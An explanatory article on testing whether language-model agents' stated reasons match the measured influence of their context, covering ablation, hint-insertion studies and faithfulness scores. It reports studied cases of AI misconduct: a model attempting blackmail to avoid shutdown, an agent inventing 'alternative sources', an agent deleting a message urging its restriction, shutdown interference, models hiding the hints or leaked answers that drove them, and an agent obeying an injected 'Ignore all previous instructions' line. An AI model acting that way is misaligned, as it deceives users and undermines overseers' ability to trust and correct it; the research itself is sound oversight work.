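# Checking language-model agents' stated reasons against the measured influence of their context

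## What are stated reasons and ablation-measured influence?

A language-model agent is software in which a language model reads information, decides what to do and acts through tools such as an email client or a code editor. Agents often give reasons for their actions. To find out whether a reason affected a decision, researchers change part of what the agent read, run the agent again many times and count how often the decision changes.

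In *Why did my model do that?*, Aditya and Gerson asked one such agent, running on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, to improve an email asking investors to fund a company based in Myanmar. According to a legal review in the company's files, its main client was a government agency that used the product to watch an ethnic minority. In many runs, the agent added a warning for the investors to the email. Before one of these warnings, it wrote that it could not "in good conscience" improve the pitch without disclosure, then added that silence might expose the investors to legal liability. The agent may have acted out of concern for the minority or for the investors. Its instructions also mentioned that people rarely checked the logs of this workflow, which may have influenced it too. Nobody can determine which of these factors led to the warning by reading the agent's text more closely.

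### The agent and its context

Everything a model has before it when it writes its next piece of text is its context. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, describe an agent's work as a loop. At step $t$ the agent receives an observation $o_t$ and produces an action $a_t$, which depends on the whole history $H_t$ up to that point:

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid H_t), \qquad H_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \dots, o_t)$$

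Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$. The opening observation $o_0$ holds the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) or the user's request. Later observations include documents, stored memories and the results of tool calls (commands the model uses to operate other software). Actions include the tool calls and the agent's reasoning, so what the agent writes while reasoning becomes part of what it reads at the next step. A context element is any separable part of this material, such as an instruction, a file, one fact in a file or the identity of an email's recipient. A log of the context shows what information was available to the agent, but, as *From Evidence to Action* (2026) points out, it does not establish what the model relied on.

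The same context can lead to different decisions. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one), and the software around it normally picks one at random in proportion to those probabilities. A different early word can lead the reasoning to a different conclusion. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, built a simulated company in which an email agent learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was hiding an affair. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, attempted blackmail in 80 of 100 runs of the same prompt. Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) note in *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* that this variance makes it harder to isolate the effect of any change. Researchers therefore compare the share of runs in which the agent takes the action.

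### Four kinds of stated reason

A stated reason is a consideration that the model cites for its decision. Researchers collect such reasons in four ways.

The chain of thought is the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers or acts. It comes early enough that it can influence the decision, and collecting it requires nothing extra where the developer lets people see it. But agents also use it to weigh considerations that they go on to reject. In the runs where Kimi K2.5 kept quiet about the surveillance, it often raised the same ethical worries first. A consideration that appears in the reasoning is therefore not necessarily a reason for the action.

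A justification attached to a tool call is shorter and belongs to one action. Aditya and Gerson required an audit note with each call that updated the email. Requiring a note may change the behaviour it is meant to explain. Researchers in *OverAct* (2026) made agents tie every planned call to specific words in the user's request to restrain them, and excess tool use fell, though not in every model. Even asking for a one-sentence explanation can shift a choice. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) found this effect in most of the conversational models it tested on risky gambles. So anyone who adds a note has to compare action rates with and without it.

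When a model is asked about a decision afterwards, it answers in a fresh computation that starts from the decision already made. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) stresses that nothing guarantees this computation is connected to whatever drove the decision. The model may construct a plausible story from the outcome alone. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) accordingly treats such post-hoc explanations as a separate category from chains of thought. After runs in which the model had warned investors, Aditya and Gerson asked it what about emailing an investor had made it want to disclose. The options they offered were protecting the recipient, holding the company accountable, or something else.

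A forced ranking of motives is a stricter version of the follow-up question. A model that can answer freely may endorse every respectable motive it is offered. Aditya and Gerson had the model rank its top five motives, once in the first person and once in the third, so it had to put some below others. The ranking is easier to compare with measured influence, but it has the same weakness as any other answer given after the fact.

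### Ablation, insertion and effect

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that researchers usually do not know the true causes of a model's behaviour, so they cannot check an explanation against them directly. Nor does good reasoning in an explanation show that it is accurate. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) recorded 108 passages, some of them well reasoned, in which an agent argued against using doubtful customer records. The paper claimed only that this justification accompanied the careful behaviour, and left open whether the justification caused it. To test for influence, researchers can change the context and observe whether the behaviour changes.

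An ablation removes a context element or replaces it with a neutral one. Replacement is often cleaner, because deleting a file may leave instructions that refer to it. Aditya and Gerson, for example, kept the legal review in place but swapped its surveillance content for mundane material. An insertion adds an element, such as a cue that points to one answer to a quiz question. Researchers can also reverse a fact, for instance by rewriting a passage on risks to investors so that it promises no risk. Any such deliberate change is called a counterfactual edit.

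The effect of an element $k$ on an action is the difference between two rates:

$$\text{Effect}(k) = P(\text{action} \mid C) - P(\text{action} \mid C \setminus k)$$

$C$ is the full context, and $C \setminus k$ is the same context with $k$ removed or neutralised. For an insertion, $C$ is the version that contains the added cue. Suppose an agent warns investors in 60 of 100 runs, but in only 40 of 100 after a researcher removes one fact. The effect of that fact is 20 percentage points. A negative effect would mean that the fact had made the agent less likely to warn investors. With 100 runs on each side, the 95% margin of error is about 14 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from 6 to 34 points. An apparent effect of 5 points from the same number of runs could easily be due to chance.

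The formula adapts an older one. *ContextCite* (2024) and *AttriBoT* (2024) trace a model's response to parts of its context by asking how much less likely the response becomes when a part is missing:

$$\log p(R \mid Q, C) - \log p(R \mid Q, C \setminus \{s_i\})$$

$R$ is the recorded response, $Q$ the question and $s_i$ the removed part. Qian and colleagues extend this method to agents' actions. It needs no repeated runs, since one pass through the model scores each removal. But it requires access to the model's probabilities, and it scores only one exact wording, while an agent can warn an investor in many ways. The difference between action rates is a more direct measure of influence on whether the agent warns at all.

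Percentage points can understate changes in rare behaviour. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) note in *Propensity Inference* that a rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 50% to 54% are both four points, although the first makes the behaviour five times as common. They prefer odds ratios, which treat the first change as much larger. For behaviour that is already common, percentage points are easier to read and rarely mislead.

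### Four possible outcomes

A consideration may or may not be among the agent's stated reasons, and it may or may not affect what the agent does. Suppose a shopper buys a brand of coffee and explains that it was cheap and had a fair-trade label, and that the shop could rerun her visit with one thing changed, as researchers can with an agent.

| Outcome | Factor in the shop | What the reruns show |
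|---|---|---|
| Cited and influential | The price, which she mentions | When the rival brand costs the same, she usually buys the rival |
| Cited but not influential | The fair-trade label, which she mentions | When a sticker hides the label, she buys the coffee just as often |
| Influential but not cited | The shelf at eye level, which she never mentions | When the coffee stands on the bottom shelf, she usually walks past it |
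| Neither | The music, which she never mentions | Different music changes nothing |

The shopper is not necessarily lying. She may care about fair trade and also have had a second reason that was enough by itself, so hiding the fair-trade label would not change her choice.

The shelf's height made her more likely to act on her wish for coffee, but it gave her no reason to want coffee. Aditya and Gerson distinguish motivating factors, which give an agent a reason to act, from enabling factors, which make it more likely to act on a reason it already has. The remark about rarely checked logs in the funding-email task may be an enabling factor. An agent that leaves such a factor out of its list of motives has omitted an influence, but it has not necessarily misreported its motives.

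An agent's explanation may also omit a factor for more than one reason. The computation that produced the explanation may not have involved the factor, or it may have used the factor without naming it. *What Would Falsify It?* argues that these two cases look identical from outside. Both cause the same practical problem for someone who relies on the agent's account.

### The context and the reasoning text

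There is a second experiment that people easily confuse with ablation. Here the researcher leaves the context alone and edits the chain of thought, to see whether the text the model wrote actually drives its answer. In the notation of *Position* (2026), slightly adapted, the model first samples a chain of thought $c$ from the context $x$, and then samples an answer or action $a$ from the context and the chain of thought together. The overall action rate adds up over all the reasoning the model might have written:

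$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_c p(c \mid x)\, p(a \mid x, c)$$

An ablation changes $x$ wherever it appears, so it measures both the influence that passes through the reasoning and the influence that goes directly from context to action. The direct route is the shortcut that *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) warns about. An edit to the reasoning instead holds $x$ fixed and changes only $c$.

Early experiments of this second type made simple changes to a model's reasoning. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) describes adding mistakes to the reasoning and paraphrasing it; *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) also cut it short. If the answer stays the same despite such changes, the model is probably not relying on the reasoning. More recent work has applied the idea to agents. In *The belief-action gap in language model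 agents* (2026), researchers injected a rival action into an agent's reasoning. The agent's preferred action switched to the rival every time when the probability of its original choice was below 0.7, but in 62.5% of cases once that probability had reached 0.95. Reasoning text can clearly influence an agent's choice, though less so when the agent already strongly favors one action.

The two experiments can lead to opposite conclusions about the same transcript. Suppose a quiz question comes with a remark that a professor favours answer B. The model writes a strained argument for B, never mentions the professor, and answers B. Corrupting the argument changes the answer, so the reasoning text drives the answer. But the model would not have argued for B without the professor's remark, and a reader can't tell that from the argument. The reverse can happen when a model settles on its answer before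 reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports decoding a model's final answer from its internal activations before the model had written any reasoning. Such a model might correctly name the factor that influenced its answer, yet editing its reasoning would not change the answer.

Both lines of research use the word faithfulness, meaning the degree to which stated reasons match what influenced a decision, and *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) treats them as complementary. Edits to the context matter more for judging whether an agent has disclosed its reasons, because a chain of thought may influence a decision and still leave out what prompted it.

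### From reasons to goals

People who investigate an agent's reasons usually want to know what goal it pursues, because the agent will keep that goal in the next situation. For example, they might want to know what goal led an agent to delete a message recommending that its operators restrict it. *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a summary of research by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), discusses such acts.

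The agent may have acted out of self-interest because it wants to stay in operation, in which case it would presumably also resist a restriction that reached it by another route. If it acted for ethical reasons, it may have believed that the restriction would harm customers who depend on the agent, and it should let the message through once it learns that another system will serve them equally well. If it was following an instruction to clear out administrative mail, it would delete a routine message about parking just as readily. If it mistook the message for spam, a clearer label would prevent the mistake.

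The deletion looks the same in all four cases. *Model Incrimination* therefore argues that concerning behaviour cannot by itself establish misalignment (aims that conflict with what developers or users intend). It proposes that investigators read the chain of thought to form hypotheses about the motive, then test those hypotheses by changing the agent's environment. UK AISI suggests that if clarifying the instructions stops the deletions, ambiguity is a reasonable explanation, whereas if deletions become more frequent when the agent's goals conflict with those of its operators, misalignment becomes more likely.

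Some edits cannot distinguish between the motives at issue. Järviniemi and colleagues consider a model that interferes with its own shutdown less often than other models do. It may care less about its own survival, or it may be more reluctant to interfere with procedures that humans have set up. Both explanations predict the same behavior during shutdowns, but they predict different behavior under threats that look nothing like a shutdown. Järviniemi and colleagues propose varying whether interference could change the outcome, which bears directly on self-preservation.

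Even then, ablation measures the effect of a context element, and any goal behind that effect has to be inferred. When a conflict of goals makes deletions more frequent, the agent may be pursuing its own ends, or, as UK AISI concedes, the conflict may merely have made the option of deleting more salient. Distinguishing these explanations would take another edit, perhaps one that draws attention to deletion while the agent's goals match its operators' goals.

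## How is a stated reason scored against a measured effect?

Researchers compare each context element's effect on the agent's decisions with its citation rate, the share of runs in which the agent gives that element as a reason.

In a hypothetical case, an online shop uses an agent to decide on refunds. A customer has asked for her money back, and the agent's context includes a fraud flag on her account, a policy clause that allows refunds only for goods damaged in transit, and a rude message from her. The agent refuses the refund in 60 of 100 runs and explains each decision in a short note.

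### The scoring procedure

An investigator begins by listing the context elements that might have affected the decision. The agent's notes suggest some but may omit others, so she also goes through the file herself. For this step, *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) used a second language model to list every distinct concept in a question.

For each element, she writes an edit that changes only that element. She deletes the fraud flag in one version and the policy clause in another, and in a third she rewrites the rude message politely, keeping its facts. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) describes replacement edits for legal questions, which keep the facts of the case but swap the treaty provision, precedent or contractual obligation the model was asked about for an unrelated one. If the verdict stays the same, the model may have named the right authority without relying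 on it.

She then runs the original context and each edited version 100 times, 400 runs in all, with the same model and settings. The original should get no fewer runs than the edited versions, because every effect is measured as a difference from it and any chance error in its result distorts them all.

A judge, usually another language model, labels each run for the action and for the reasons cited. The action is easy to label here, since the agent either refuses or pays, but the reasons are harder. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) had three automatic judges label the same 10,276 reasoning texts, all from runs in which a planted hint had changed a model's answer. The judges found an acknowledgement of the hint in 74.4%, 82.6% and 69.7% of the texts. They differed mainly in what they counted as an acknowledgement. A search for set phrases accepts any mention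 of the hint, whereas Young intended the strictest judge, Claude Sonnet 4, to accept only texts that treated the hint as a reason for the answer. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of 12 models under the most lenient judge and seventh under the strictest. In the refund case, the investigator has to decide in advance whether "the customer was rude, but that is irrelevant" counts as citing the tone.

Next she matches the cited reasons to the elements. "Company policy" clearly refers to the clause, but "concerns about this account" could refer to the flag or to the customer's order history. Some reasons, such as fairness to other customers, match nothing in the file, so no ablation of the file can test them. She should settle these matches before she sees the measured effects. Otherwise she may resolve the doubtful ones in favor of her view of the agent.

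Finally she sets the citation rates beside the effects. Here the citation rates are shares of the 60 refusals in the original context.

| Element | Refusals without it | Effect (points) | 95% interval | Citation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud flag | 20 of 100 | 40 | 28 to 52 | 50% |
| Policy clause | 55 of 100 | 5 | −9 to 19 | 95% |
| Rude tone | 40 of 100 | 20 | 6 to 34 | 0% |

The intervals come from the usual formula for a difference between two rates, where $p_1$ is the refusal rate with the element, $p_0$ the rate without it, and $n$ the number of runs on each side:

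$$(p_1 - p_0) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_0(1-p_0)}{n}}$$

The margin of error for the policy clause is $1.96\sqrt{(0.24 + 0.2475)/100}$, or about 14 points. The interval includes zero, so we cannot tell from these runs whether the clause affected the refusal rate, although nearly every refusal cites it. The customer's tone did affect the rate, but no refusal mentions it. The fraud flag had the largest effect, but only half of the refusals cite it.

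A rank correlation condenses the comparison into one number. By effect, the order is flag, tone, clause. By citation rate, it is clause, flag, tone. If $d_k$ is the difference between an element's two ranks and $m$ is the number of elements, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_k d_k^2}{m(m^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6(1 + 4 + 1)}{3 \times 8} = -0.5$$

A correlation of 1 would mean that the two orders match, and −1 that one reverses the other. The negative result suggests that the agent tends to cite what mattered less, but three elements are too few to establish that, since half of their possible orderings give −0.5 or lower. The result is also fragile, because the clause and the tone differ by 15 refusals, with a margin of error of about 14, and the correlation would be +0.5 if they swapped places. With so few elements, the individual rows of the table are more informative than the correlation.

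### Three measures from question answering

Researchers first worked out such scores on short questions with a fixed set of answers, where a rerun costs almost nothing. Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, inserted words into a question and looked for cases where the answer changed but the explanation did not mention the new words. This is the counterfactual test. Suppose a model $f$ gives the answer $\hat{y}$ to a question $x$. The researchers insert a set of words $W$ to make $x'$, and the model now gives the answer $\hat{y}'$ with the explanation $\hat{e}'$. The explanation is unfaithful if

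$$\hat{y}' \neq \hat{y} \quad \text{and} \quad W \cap \hat{e}' = \varnothing$$

In one of their examples, a model read that a man in a black suit was playing an instrument and had to judge the sentence "A tall person in a suit." It answered that the text neither supported nor contradicted the sentence. When the researchers changed "suit" to "blue suit", the model reasonably switched its answer to contradiction, but it explained that "a man is not a tall person" and didn't mention blue.

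Atanasova and colleagues tested versions of T5-base, a small language model, that they had trained to answer and explain. To find insertions that changed the answer, they used a second trained model and also tried random adjectives and adverbs. The worst result was on a set of common-sense questions, where they found such an insertion for 67% of questions. The explanation left out the inserted words in 88% of those cases, so they found unfaithful explanations for 59% of all questions. The highest totals on the other two datasets were 37% and 52%. These totals depend on the search as well as the model, because a more thorough search finds more words that change the answer. Atanasova and colleagues warn against reading them as overall rates of unfaithfulness. They also concede that an inserted word may work indirectly, by shifting the model's focus to another part of the sentence, but hold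 that the explanation should still mention it.

*The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model can pass this test by repeating the whole question in its explanation, because the explanation then mentions every influential word, along with every word that had no influence. The test also treats influence as all or nothing. A word that moves an answer's probability from 49% to 51% may count as influential, while one that moves it from 1% to 49% does not, because the model's top answer stays the same.

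Their correlational counterfactual test deals with both problems. It measures influence by the total variation distance between the model's answer probabilities before the insertion, $P$, and after it, $Q$:

$$\text{TVD}(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y |P(y) - Q(y)|$$

The score is the correlation, over many insertions, between this distance and a variable that is 1 when the explanation mentions the inserted word and 0 when it does not. A model scores well only if it mentions influential words more often than less influential ones.

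The two tests gave opposite rankings when Meta's Llama 2 70B explained its answers on two tasks. Its explanations for multiple-choice common-sense questions omitted 24% of the words that had changed its answer, compared with 29% when it judged whether one sentence followed from another. That made the common-sense explanations slightly better on the older test. On the newer test they were much worse, with a correlation of only 0.08 against 0.41 for the sentence task. The common-sense explanations often repeated large parts of the question, so they mentioned influential words largely by accident. An agent that lists every rule in its instructions before each decision would get the same undeserved credit from a judge that counts only mentions.

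Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* that correlation has its own weakness, because it depends on what share of the inserted words influence the model's answer. Suppose that a model mentions 80% of influential words and 20% of the others. If half of the inserted words are influential, the correlation between influence and mention is 0.60. If only 5% are, it falls to 0.31, although the model mentions each kind of word at the same rate as before. Random insertions rarely change an answer, so the second case is the usual one. Siegel and colleagues proposed treating mentions as a classifier's guesses about which words were influential. They prompt the model for explanations of different lengths, record the share of influential and of uninfluential words that each mentions, and compute the area under the curve. A score of 0.5 means that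 the mentions carry no information about which words were influential. Across 75 models, the larger and more capable ones did better on every measure.

The same work introduced a simplified correlation that uses only whether the top answer changed. It accounted for 92% of the variation in the original score. It is also easier to apply to agents because it doesn't need the model's probabilities, which many developers do not release.

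Single inserted words are still a poor match for the reasons people care about, so Matton and colleagues instead edited whole concepts, such as the age of two job candidates. They asked GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse, and it chose the woman over the man in 74% of 100 runs. When they swapped the candidates' genders and kept everything else the same, it chose the other candidate, now a woman, in 70% of runs. Its explanations cited age, skills and personality, but never gender.

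They define the causal effect of a concept $C_m$ in a question $x$ as the average shift in the model's answers when the concept takes another value:

$$\text{CE}(x, C_m) = \frac{1}{|\mathbb{C}'_m|}\sum_{c' \in \mathbb{C}'_m} D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(Y \mid x_{c \to c'}) \,\|\, P(Y \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\mathbb{C}'_m$ is the set of alternative values, $x_{c \to c'}$ is the question with the original value $c$ changed to $c'$, and $Y$ is the answer. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. The explanation-implied effect is a citation rate, averaged over the original question and its edited versions:

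$$\text{EE}(x, C_m) = \frac{1}{|\mathbb{C}_m|}\sum_{c' \in \mathbb{C}_m} P(C_m \in E \mid x_{c \to c'})$$

The set $\mathbb{C}_m$ includes the original value, and $C_m \in E$ means that the explanation implies the concept influenced the answer. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two quantities across all concepts in the question.

A single question has few concepts, and Matton and colleagues collected only 50 responses to each version. They therefore estimated the effects jointly across questions, using a statistical model that assumes related concepts have effects of similar size. On 30 questions designed to bring out social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On 30 questions from medical licensing exams, they scored 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34, in the same order. These scores are too uncertain to establish which model explained itself best. For GPT-3.5 on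 the bias questions, the 90% interval runs from 0.42 to 1.00.

The results for individual concepts are more useful than an overall score because they show which influential concepts the explanations omit. One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asked who was generally incompetent. For GPT-3.5, the men's tasks had an effect of 0.37 and appeared in every explanation, which produced a fairly high score of 0.72. But the men's wealth had an effect of 0.28 and appeared in only 2% of explanations. In a medical case, Claude 3.5 Sonnet always cited the patient's vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07, but never cited her mental state on arrival, which had the largest effect of any concept (0.32).

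A more basic objection applies to all three measures. According to Siegel and colleagues, *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) claims that many faithfulness tests measure only self-consistency, the agreement among a model's own outputs. That description fits the refund table, which compares refusals with notes and contains no data on the model's internals. The shop's owner can still learn from the table that a polite customer is more likely to get a refund.

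### What changes for agents

An agent has no fixed list of answers and can refuse, pay half, ask for a photograph or pass the case to a colleague, so a researcher has to decide which actions count as the same before comparing rates. Its decisions may also vary from run to run. Siegel and colleagues removed most such variation in 2024 by always taking the model's most probable next word. When Aditya and Gerson applied the procedure to an agent, they used a language model to label both the actions and the stated motives.

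Agents also gather their own evidence. If the fraud flag is removed, the refund agent may look up the customer's earlier orders and discover something else. The measured effect then includes everything that follows from the edit. This is useful to the shop's owner if she is thinking of removing the flag, but less useful for judging a note that cites only the flag.

The result also depends on how the context is edited. *From Evidence to Action* reports that agents sometimes went ahead with an action after researchers had withheld the evidence that should have decided it. Agents responded more strongly when the person making the request contradicted the evidence. An agent may therefore pass a test that deletes the fraud flag but fail one that adds a message saying the flag was a mistake, or the reverse.

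A long run may contain hundreds of candidate elements, too many to edit one by one. Qian and colleagues narrow the search by working back from a single recorded action. They divide the run into components $C_1, C_2, \dots$, each of which is one observation or one action. Then they show the model the run again, one component at a time, and after each step compute how probable the recorded action $a_T$ has become:

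$$\psi_i = \log p(a_T \mid C_1, \dots, C_i), \qquad g_i = \psi_i - \psi_{i-1}$$

The component with the largest gain $g_i$ is the pivotal step. Within it, they give each sentence $s$ two scores. The drop is the score that *AttriBoT* uses, the fall in the action's log-probability when they remove the sentence from the full context up to that step, written $H$. The hold compares the log-probability given the sentence alone with the log-probability given $H$:

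$$\text{Hold}(s) = \log p(a_T \mid s) - \log p(a_T \mid H)$$

When they add the two, the full-context term cancels, leaving $\log p(a_T \mid s) - \log p(a_T \mid H \setminus s)$. This is the action's log-probability given only the sentence, minus its log-probability given the rest of the context. A sentence scores high when the action is likely given that sentence alone and unlikely given everything else.

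In one of Qian and colleagues' test cases, an agent with access to private emails was asked to read a message about a project and sent the user's address to a stranger. The pivotal step was the email returned by the agent's tool, and the top sentence was a hidden instruction that began "Ignore all previous instructions." In another case, more directly relevant to stated reasons, an agent failed to find a report online, claimed to have found "alternative sources" and wrote a training manual based on the report anyway. The analysis traced the manual mainly to the user's request, which had described the report's findings, and Qian and colleagues conclude that the agent invented the sources.

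The researchers tested the method on eight runs of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, seven of which they designed. Five people marked the sentences they thought most likely to have contributed to the agent's action, and only sentences that all five marked counted as correct. The method's top-ranked sentence was correct in 93.75% of cases, compared with 81.25% for both *ContextCite* and the simpler approach of removing one sentence at a time. Those percentages correspond to 15 and 13 out of 16, so the difference may be only two cases.

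This is weak evidence that the method finds causes, because the five people judged by reading. The result shows only that the method picks sentences that look important to readers. Ablation is most valuable where readers would guess wrong, as they might about the customer's tone. The gains also depend on order, so if an early memory and a later document contain the same information, the memory gets most of the credit. It would be safer to treat the pivotal sentence as a candidate for the first step of the scoring procedure, then delete it and rerun the agent.

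### Average effects and single runs

When the refund agent writes in its note that it refused because of the policy clause, it makes a claim about a single run. The measured effect of 5 points, which describes 100 runs, cannot confirm or refute that claim, because nobody can replay the same run without the clause. Even with the same random numbers, removing the clause alters the probability of each word, and the two texts soon diverge.

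The averages still limit how many refusals could have depended on the clause. If such replays were possible and there were no sampling error, removing the clause could, at one extreme, turn 5 of the 60 refusals into refunds and change nothing else. At the other extreme, it could turn 45 refusals into refunds and all 40 refunds into refusals, which also leaves 55 refusals. The second pattern could happen because a clause about damaged goods gives the agent a reason to refuse if it doubts the damage and a reason to refund if it believes the customer. So anywhere from 5 to 45 of the 60 refusals may have depended on the clause, and the 57 notes that cite it cannot all be right that the refusal depended on it. For the fraud flag, the range is 40 to 60, so any single note that cites the flag is more likely to be right, though the agent might have refused in that run anyway.

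Resampling estimates an element's effect at one point in a single run. The researcher keeps the run's history up to just before the decision, edits that element and generates many continuations. The result is still an average over those continuations, and if the edit deletes information, the saved reasoning may already repeat it.

The edits are needed because comparing runs that cite a reason with runs that do not can greatly overstate the reason's effect. In the refund case, 57 of the 60 refusals cite the policy clause. Suppose that 10 of the 40 refunds cite it too. The agent then refused in 57 of the 67 runs that cite the clause (85%) and in 3 of the 33 that do not (9%), a gap of 76 points. Deleting the clause lowered refusals by only 5 points.

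The comparison is misleading because all of these runs contained the clause. They differed in what the agent wrote, which nobody assigned at random. An agent already inclined to refuse may cite the clause in its note to justify refusing. In an experiment, the researcher decides which runs contain the clause, so the agent's inclinations cannot affect that choice.

The same caution applies when such a comparison finds no difference. Aditya and Gerson checked whether their agent behaved differently when it suspected a test, and found nearly identical rates in runs where it voiced the suspicion and runs where it did not. That is reassuring, but the agent may have suspected a test without saying so, and the runs where it voiced suspicion may have differed in other ways that hid an effect. Adding or removing the signs of a test would answer the question more directly.

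## Do models mention the hints that change their answers?

The investigator in the refund case had to work out which parts of the file mattered. Researchers can avoid that problem by adding an influence themselves. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a cue that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a professor favours B. If the model switches to B, they check whether its chain of thought mentions the professor. In these hint-insertion studies, the citation rate is the share of switched answers whose chain of thought mentions the cue.

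Some answers would have switched to the cued option even without the cue, because a model doesn't always give the same answer when asked twice. Suppose researchers add the cue to 1,000 questions, and 200 answers switch to the cued option. When they ask the same questions twice without any cue, 50 answers switch to that option, so the cue accounts for only about 150 of the 200 switches. If 60 of the 200 transcripts mention the cue, the raw citation rate is 30%. The corrected rate is 60 out of 150, or 40%, assuming the model never mentions the cue when it switches by chance. Without this correction, a study underestimates how often models mention the cues that change their answers.

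The correction matters most when the model was undecided to begin with. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, measured this by asking three small models the same questions 200 to 500 times, with and without a cue. If $p$ is the share of runs that give the cued answer without the cue, and $p'$ the share with it, their results roughly fit

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \log\frac{p}{1-p} + \Delta$$

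where the average shift $\Delta$ stays about the same for any $p$ between 10% and 90%. If $\Delta$ is 1, the cue raises a 10% share to 23% and a 50% share to 73%. In the second case, a study that runs the question once without the cue and once with it would credit the cue with every switch to the cued answer. About two thirds of those switches (50 out of 73) would have happened without it.

When the cue was someone's opinion, a professor's changed the models' answers more than a friend's did, but a dog's changed them about as much as a friend's. One model wrote that it "must trust the Dog's intuition." Guo and colleagues did not count how often the models' responses acknowledged the cue's influence.

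### Citation rates from 2023 to 2026

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced the method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They biased models on difficult reasoning tasks, for instance by attributing an answer to an expert or by giving worked examples whose correct answers followed a pattern. Young reports in *Lie to Me* (2026) that these biases systematically shifted the models' answers and that the models' explanations never mentioned them.

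In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues applied the idea to models trained to write long chains of thought. They used six kinds of cue on questions from MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, and GPQA, a graduate-level science set. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cues that changed its answers 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Both models are from early 2025.

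*Unspoken Hints* (Marioriyad, Adim and colleagues, 2025) tested two older models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2 Flash, on 100 problems from each of four collections. The problems had no multiple-choice options, since these already give a model some help. On competition mathematics, GPT-4o solved 18% of the problems unaided and 71% when the prompt contained the correct answer, labelled as restricted data. It acknowledged the leaked answer in 3% of its responses, which include responses to problems it could have solved unaided. Because the leak raised its accuracy by 53 percentage points, GPT-4o disclosed the leak in at most about 6% of the solutions that depended on it, even if every acknowledgement was in one of those solutions.

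The instructions may have contributed to this omission, because they allowed only reasoning steps and a final answer. The leaked line also asked a research assistant to delete it before showing the problem to a model, so GPT-4o had some reason to treat the line as not meant for it.

Models mentioned cues far more often when using them took visible work. Gemini 2 Flash never acknowledged the cue when a professor plainly stated the correct answer to the competition problems, but it did so in about 78% of responses when the professor gave an arithmetic expression that the model had to evaluate.

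Young ran the largest of these experiments, using 12 models with public parameters, 498 questions and six kinds of cue modelled on those of Chen and colleagues. One kind only reordered the options and rarely changed an answer. The other five produced the 10,276 switched answers on which three automatic judges disagreed. The rates below come from the strictest judge.

| What the cue told the model | Switched answers | Citation rate |
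|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor favours this option | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this option as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone found this option by breaking into the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

In Young's tests, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the cue in 74.8% of cases, almost twice the rate that Chen and colleagues had found for it a year earlier. Young suggests that his more explicit wording may explain part of the gap. He gave the professor credentials, described the grader in plain English where Chen and colleagues had used a snippet of code, and explicitly told the model to use the stolen answer. Such wording may raise the number of switched answers by making the cue more convincing, and the citation rate by giving the model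 more to mention. The judge's broader criteria and updates to the model may have added to the difference. A citation rate depends on the wording of the cue and the judge's rules as well as on the model. Young also ran each question only once without a cue and did not correct for chance, so the corrected rates would probably be somewhat higher.

Among the 12 models, the rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the variation. The difference between the reasoning and the final answers was larger. A keyword search found the cue in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but in only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, it found the cue in 93% of the reasoning texts and none of the final answers.

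Results for commercial systems are also mixed. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) gave Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini medical questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and each adopted that answer in at least 74% of cases. Claude mentioned the hint in 51% of the cases with a wrong hint, while ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did.

The most recent evidence covers several models released in 2026. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested eleven models on 60 GPQA questions each. They kept only questions that a model had answered correctly in at least two of four attempts, so that it had less need of a cue. The simple cue was a wrong answer in a block of metadata. To measure hidden influence, they subtracted the rate at which the model picks the cued answer without any cue:

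$$P(\text{cued answer, cue not acknowledged} \mid \text{cue}) - P(\text{cued answer} \mid \text{no cue})$$

The difference was positive for every model, ranging from 3 points for GPT-OSS-120B and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 to 38 points for GPT-5.5. These figures are probably too low, because they assume that models never mentioned the hint when their answer matched it by accident.

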